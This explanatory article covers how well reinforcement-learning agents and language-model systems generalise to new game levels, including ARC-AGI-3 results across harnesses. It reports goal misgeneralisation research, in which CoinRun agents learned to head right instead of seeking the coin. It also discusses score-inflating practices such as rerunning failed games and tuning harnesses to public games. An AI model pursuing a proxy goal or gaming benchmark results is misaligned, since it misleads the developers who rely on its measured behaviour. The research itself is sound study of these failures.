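| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 6.7 |
| Guess at random, with equal chances | 2.0 |
| Guess at random, favouring "shirt" | 1.7 |
| Try "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.5 |

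Always guessing "shirt" loses 20 points a third of the time, an average of 6.7. Trying "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" loses nothing if the answer is "shirt", 1 point if it is "coat" and 2 if it is "dress", an average of 0.5, but this strategy requires memory. Without memory, an agent does best by guessing each category with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. The square roots of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, so the agent should guess "shirt" half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

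On the training pictures, the agent can learn every answer and never needs a second guess. Training reward therefore can't teach it what to do after a mistake. In general, a finite training set is consistent with many possible environments, and the agent can't tell which of them it is in. Its expected test score is:

expected score = sum over possible environments of P(environment | training levels) × score in that environment

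Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden because the agent lacks knowledge. They prove that the best policy can consist of actions that would be wrong in every environment. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons or neither. In one environment the first button earns 1 point and the second loses 2, and in the other the values are reversed. If both environments are equally likely, either button loses half a point on average. The agent should therefore press neither, even though in each environment one of the buttons would be better.

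Training on more levels reduces this problem by making the agent less uncertain, but two agents trained on the same levels can still handle uncertainty differently. Ghosh and colleagues trained four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the same 200 Procgen levels and penalised them for disagreeing with a combined policy, which considers any action that at least one of the four favours. The combined policy beat ordinary PPO on new levels in *Maze*, *Heist* and *Dodgeball*, and matched it in *BigFish*. With only 50 *Maze* levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below the untrained network's, while the combined policy avoided this decline.

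This may also help explain why Keshari's *Miner* agents did so much better on new levels when the test program sampled their actions. An agent that varies its actions is less likely to get stuck on one mistake. An agent can therefore score low on new levels because it sticks too firmly to its first guess, as well as because it knows too little about the game.

### Random physics and 700,000 games

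The best evidence that broad training builds general skill comes from agents trained on random tasks and then tested on tasks that people designed. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles. In each, the agent controls motors and thrusters and must make a green shape touch a blue one but nothing red. The researchers trained PPO agents for 5 billion steps and tested them on 74 hand-made levels, including a walking robot, a catapult and a pinball table.

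The agents solved most of the small hand-made levels without practice, fewer of the medium ones, and few of the large ones. Small levels have at most three shapes besides the floor, ceiling and walls, while large levels have up to 12. Random levels include a much smaller share of the possible arrangements of 12 shapes than of three, which could explain the decline. But the large hand-made levels are also harder, and Matthews and colleagues suspect that more of the large random levels were impossible to solve.

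The number of levels was not enough in itself. Agents that practised on large levels drawn purely at random did worse on the hand-made ones than a policy that pressed buttons at random. The better agents practised on levels with high "learnability":

learnability = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the agent's current success rate on the level. A level the agent wins half the time scores 0.25, and one it always or never wins scores 0.

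In one hand-made level, a car has to back away from the goal to build up enough speed to jump a gap. An agent that trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the goal. The general agent had never seen the level but succeeded about 5% of the time, and after a little practice it succeeded reliably. It can't have copied a solution to this level, although it may have practised similar movements in random ones. Matthews and colleagues report this kind of advantage in only two of the 74 levels.

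The generator could produce the hand-made levels, so strictly speaking the test doesn't go beyond the training distribution. It is still much harder than a random split, because a random generator is very unlikely to produce a working catapult.

DeepMind's XLand agents trained on a wider range of goals. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) generated three-dimensional worlds and gave each player a goal built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. After about 700,000 games, the agent earned some reward in every held-out task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The researchers estimated that the relations could form more than 10³⁷ two-player games, so the agent had practised on only a tiny fraction of them.

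That comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, because the games reuse about 200 relations. Hide and seek needs only one relation, whether a player can see the opponent. An agent can also earn some reward without playing well, and Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally useful rather than ideal for any particular task. The agent received its goal at the start, whereas players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover theirs. But it learned to experiment, moving things around until it recognised that it had met the goal. That habit is useful in unfamiliar games and isn't a memorised solution to any of them.

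*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extended this work with a new version of XLand whose richer rules require the agent to adapt. The agent attempts the same task several times and keeps its memory when the world resets. Training can then reward it for using one attempt to improve the next, much as the best player of the clothing game remembers failed guesses.

A huge number of tasks can also come from recombining a few parts. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built DiscoGen, which sets research problems for AI agents, such as inventing a better training method. A field with six replaceable program parts and ten datasets yields about 21.5 million tasks. Even so, when the researchers tuned an agent's instructions on a wider range of tasks, the agent did better both on similar tasks and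 in fields they had left out of the tuning. The improvement in the left-out fields is better evidence of transfer than a high score on the 21.5 million combinations would be.

### Scores against distance from training

Researchers could test the two explanations by plotting an agent's score on each test level against that level's distance from the nearest training level. If the agent succeeds by matching new levels to old ones, its score should fall as the distance grows. If it uses structure that all the levels share, its score should stay about the same, provided the distant levels are no harder.

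Stooke and colleagues defined a suitable distance for goals:

distance = situations in which exactly one of the two goals is met ÷ all situations

For example, the distance between "hold the purple sphere" and "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow one" is 1/4. The agent is either holding the purple sphere or not, and either near the yellow one or not, which gives four situations. The goals differ in only one of them, when the agent is holding the purple sphere but isn't near the yellow one.

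In the five-by-five maze, we can simply check whether each test maze has a near neighbour in the training set. Suppose an agent trained on 1,000 mazes solves 90% of test mazes that have a near neighbour and 30% of those that don't. The table shows two possible results of training on 50,000 mazes instead.

| Test mazes | 1,000 training mazes | 50,000, first possibility | 50,000, second possibility |
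|---|---|---|---|
| With a near neighbour | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Without one | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Random split | 37% | 90% | 95% |

In the first case, the agent is no better at mazes at any given distance from its training mazes. Its random-split score rises from 37% to 90% only because almost every test maze is now close to a training maze. In the second case, the agent learned something from the extra levels that also works on mazes far from those it trained on. The two cases differ by only 5 points on the random split but by 60 points on distant mazes.

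With 50,000 training mazes, only about one random test maze in 500 has no neighbour in the training set, so researchers would have to set some aside in advance, for example by choosing the test mazes first and removing all their neighbours from the training set. They would also need to match near and distant mazes for difficulty.

The choice of distance measure between levels also matters, because levels that look alike can need different solutions. Moving one wall usually leaves the old route open, but sometimes it blocks the only short path. Researchers could build test mazes that closely resemble training mazes but can't be solved by the routes that worked in those mazes. A policy that replays the route from the most similar training maze would fail every test, however densely the training set covered the space of possible mazes, while a policy that finds an open path to the key would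 still succeed.

All of this requires access to the training data, which people who test commercial language models usually lack. They can write new problems after a model's release, as Wu and colleagues did, or keep a private set that differs from anything public, as the ARC Prize Foundation does. Both methods make copying less likely, but testers still can't tell how close the nearest training example was.

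## What does a high or low score show?

An agent can get a high score without having learned what its designer intended. CoinRun agents did this for years, and the problem became clear only when researchers moved the coin. A low score can also have little to do with an agent's ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled after a change in how the harness handled the model's memory.

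### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, about six times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues had used when they almost closed the generalisation gap. During training, the coin was in its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the trained agents were competent at reaching the end of such levels.

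The researchers then put the coin at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

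An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, because the coin sometimes lies in its way. The researchers therefore estimated how many coins an agent would take if it couldn't see them. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% could easily conclude that the agent usually looked for the coin.

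### Why new seeds can't reveal the problem

CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the right end of the level, so a policy that heads for the coin and an equally skilled one that just heads right earn the same reward on every seed. Testing on more seeds wouldn't distinguish the two policies, and adding seeds to the training set wouldn't make the agent any more likely to learn the first one.

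Varying the coin's position helped far more. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels, agents ignored it much less often. Suppose a policy that ignores the coin still gets 55% of randomly placed coins by accident. It would then miss a coin in only 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9% of training levels. In a random-split test of 200 levels, it would fail about two more than a policy that looked for the coin, a difference a researcher would hardly notice. But that small loss of reward can change what an agent learns over 200 million steps.

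*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins only in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in it. Reliance on location was harder to remove in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner. As the researchers let the cheese appear in a larger region around that corner, agents got better at reaching it elsewhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

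### What had the agent learned instead?

Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't looking for it, but the agent could have been either heading right or looking for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested which by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

A PPO agent also has a second part, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. This estimate peaked just before the wall. Across 950 images, whether a coin was visible had no detectable effect on the estimate. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

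It isn't always clear that the agent has made a mistake. In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Training hadn't shown it whether the colour or the shape mattered, and a person might have made the same choice. The same argument applies to the coin experiment, since heading right was a good way to earn reward in training. But if the developer wants the agent to collect coins, it still fails to do so.

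Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from a lost skill. It compares two explanations of the agent's path: that the agent is pursuing some goal, or that it is following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. If both are equally likely beforehand:

P(has a goal | path) = P(path | has a goal) ÷ [P(path | has a goal) + P(path | fixed reactions)]

Researchers tried this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for a game like CoinRun they still have to change features by hand and watch what the agent does.

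### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games with no instructions, rose from almost zero to the maximum during 2026. When the games launched in March, the best verified score on the semi-private set was 0.51%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The best model on the verified leaderboard had reached 1.5% at the end of June, according to Karten's *Continual Harness*.

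GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. The table combines the scores ARC Prize lists for each model with those from its standard harness.

| Model | Month listed | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
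| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores in the last three rows come from the ARC Prize results of 4 December 2026, as the technology site Paktechstan reported them. Those results also cover the foundation's competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. On the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25%.

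### What a model remembers between moves

A language model doesn't store anything about a game between requests, so it chooses each move using only what it learned in training and the text the harness sends for that move.

After GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, OpenAI looked into how the official harness produced the text that the model saw. The model could see its past moves with brief notes, but the harness discarded the private reasoning behind them. Once the text exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. One grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even with one character per cell, the text could hold no more than 42 grids.

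Suppose a model takes ten moves to work out that a blue tile rotates a key. It can use the rule on its next move if it writes "blue tile rotates key", but if it writes only "moved left", it has to work out the rule again, and about 40 moves later it can no longer see the evidence.

OpenAI changed two settings from the official harness. It kept the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation (retained reasoning), and it replaced the older part of a long conversation with a summary (compaction) instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the 25 public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that the official score had measured the harness as well as the model, because the new settings match how it trains its models and how they run in its products.

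The comparison is weak in some ways because OpenAI tested its own model, used only the public games, and gave no separate score for each setting. The score of 38.3% is closer to human performance than it looks. OpenAI estimated from the official records of human play that the average tester scored 48%, because people often fail to finish a game.

### Is a standard harness fairer?

The ARC Prize Foundation replied that it uses the same approach for every model, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports this reply and a dispute over whether the foundation had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface with fewer features. Under the foundation's testing policy, ARC Prize scores should be reliable and reproducible, which is easier to achieve if companies can't bring their own software.

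ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both, with different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
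|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. Plausibly, the model needed the extra reasoning in the Standard harness to recover conclusions it had already reached. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none.

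TNW also warns against a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. Switching Astra from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter at maximum effort added another 36 points. The 92-point gap therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and is larger than the effect of either alone.

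The Standard harness has an advantage for comparing models. Claude Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Argon by 31 points on it, while their highest listed scores are almost the same. Part of that difference may come from skill at deciding what to write down, which is useful in itself. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for judging whether a model can learn the rules of a game. The people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking, and a model that works out a rule and then loses it because of the harness did understand it for a while.

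### Scores on public games

Some developers reported near-perfect scores before September, but these were on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several of them, including 100% for Tycho and 99.9% for Retrodict. ARC Prize doesn't usually check these self-reported scores.

A high public score is weaker evidence than a high private one, partly because the public games are easier. A model released after March may also have been trained on the public games. Even if it wasn't, its developers can see those 25 games and adjust the harness until it works on them, much as an agent can fit its training levels. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) calls the private games "the decisive test" of whether its own tools work on games in general.

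The way developers run their tests can raise scores further. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% with a harness called Schema. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again with another model and kept the better result, so the second run could raise the average by luck but never lower it. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with its own agent system, but the foundation's results table still lists that model at 30.2%.

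However, leaked games can't easily explain everything. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and scored 85.1%, against 13.3% for the same model in the official harness. Anything the model had memorised about the games would have been available in both harnesses. A better harness might have helped it use what it had memorised, or the developers might have fitted the harness to the games. But the results on semi-private games from September onwards make it more likely that much of the improvement came from letting models keep track of what they had learned.

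### Written rules and programs that predict the game

Many of the successful systems write down hypotheses about the rules and revise them as they play. Frieder's competition entry tests an idea about the game by trying a short series of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which it can still read when the earlier conversation is no longer available. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model, which the entry's developers did not train on the test games.

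Other systems turn the rules into a program, often called an executable world model, which predicts what each move will do. Zeng and colleagues divide the work into two problems. The system first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter, then writes a program for how each action changes them. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, the agent attaches a written prediction to every series of moves, so playing the game also tests the agent's rules.

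*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* describes a stricter check. The agent replays its past moves in its program and compares the results with what happened in the game. The program passes if:

predicted grid after move t = recorded grid after move t, for every past move t

In the version of the five-by-five maze that rewards visiting all four corners, an agent might first guess that taking the key ends the level. When it takes the key and the level continues, the replay shows the error after one attempt. If the agent then notices that its starting corner has changed colour, it might guess that it has to visit the others. It can use its program to search for a route, then follow that route in the real maze, taking 12 moves if no walls are in the way. Even if the key-seeking policy could keep learning from reward, each failure would make it only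 slightly less likely to walk to the key.

An agent doesn't always need a program to score well. In the same study, Rodionov compared an agent that kept only a written description of the game with agents that also had to maintain a program. With GPT-5.5, the description-only agent did better than the agent that maintained a program without the replay check. The agent with the check scored highest in every setting of the main study, sometimes by a small margin, but used far more computation. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the description-only agent finished every public level and needed 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

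The model's own ability also affects the score. In May, the foundation tested OpenClaw, a harness with memory and the ability to run programs, and it scored only 5.2% on the public games. In Rodionov's main study, switching to a better model often helped more than changing how the agent kept its rules. By September, ARC Prize's tests showed GPT-6 Astra writing game mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of the game.

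These systems differ from the model-free agents in earlier experiments mainly in where they store what they learn. A CoinRun agent stores everything it learns in its network's weights, which stay fixed during the test. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during a game too, but the model can add a rule to its notes after a single observation and use it on the next move.

It also starts with far more knowledge, having learned about objects, games and programming from enormous amounts of text, whereas a CoinRun agent starts with random weights. The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore don't show what a model-free agent could learn from scratch. They also don't show that learning from reward is unnecessary, since one of Frieder's selected entries switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning.

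### Do the high scores show understanding?

The case for understanding is strong if the word refers only to how a system acts in new situations. A system that finishes nearly all the semi-private games in fewer actions than the typical successful person can't be replaying stored routes or winning by trial and error. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the foundation called the model's results "a meaningful step change" in performance.

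The model loses a third of its score when the harness discards its reasoning, but this doesn't show that it failed to understand the rules when it had access to that reasoning. It may have learned the rules and then forgotten them, as a person with severe memory loss might solve each puzzle and have to start again a minute later. The drop is a good reason to credit the result to the model and harness together.

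The CoinRun experiment suggests a more serious objection. A program that reproduces every recorded move can still contain the wrong rule, if the right rule would have produced the same record. For example, if a level ends when the player touches a green door, and every door in the game is on the right, "touch the green door" and "touch the door on the right" fit the record equally well. An agent with either rule could get full marks.

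This did happen with weaker models. The foundation reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found what it called "True Local Effect, False World Model". According to Rodionov's summary of the review, the models saw what an action did in one place but didn't work out the correct general rule. They also finished some early levels without learning anything that helped in later ones.

This kind of mistake is unlikely to explain near-perfect scores in general, because later levels would usually expose a wrong rule. However, a system could still have learned a wrong rule about something that stays the same throughout a game. The recent scores are therefore good evidence that the best systems can learn the rules of unfamiliar games well enough to finish them, but weaker evidence about what those systems would do if a constant feature changed, such as if the door moved to the left.

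Low scores also need careful interpretation. In November, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The model may be poor at exploring, or it may have explored well but kept poor notes, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Tests that would tell more

Researchers could apply the moved-coin test to ARC-AGI-3. After an agent finishes a private game, they could add a level that separates two features that had always appeared together, such as the door's colour and its position. An agent that had learned the wrong rule would go to the wrong door. It would be more interesting to count how many moves the agent needed to notice and correct the mistake, and to compare that with the count for people who had finished the same game.

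They could also test the agent's predictions directly by showing it a position it had never reached, naming an action and asking what the grid would look like afterwards. An agent that had learned how the game works should do much better than a simple rule such as "the player moves one square and everything else stays the same". An agent that understood the rules but planned badly would still score well on this test, while one that won without understanding them would score poorly.

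Researchers could also test an agent's notes by giving them to a fresh copy of the model and letting it play the same game from the start. If it needed far fewer actions than the first copy, the notes would contain most of what the first copy had learned. Researchers could then plant a false rule in the notes. An agent that checks its rules against the game should find the error quickly, while one that only follows the notes would keep making the same mistake.

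To address the dispute about harnesses, the models should be compared with people under the same restrictions. Each person in a relay version of a game would play a few moves, leave a short note and hand over to someone who had never seen the game. If these teams also did much worse than people who played alone, the low scores in the Standard harness would be due more to the loss of memory than to the models themselves. If the teams did almost as well, that would suggest the models were poor at recording what they had found out.
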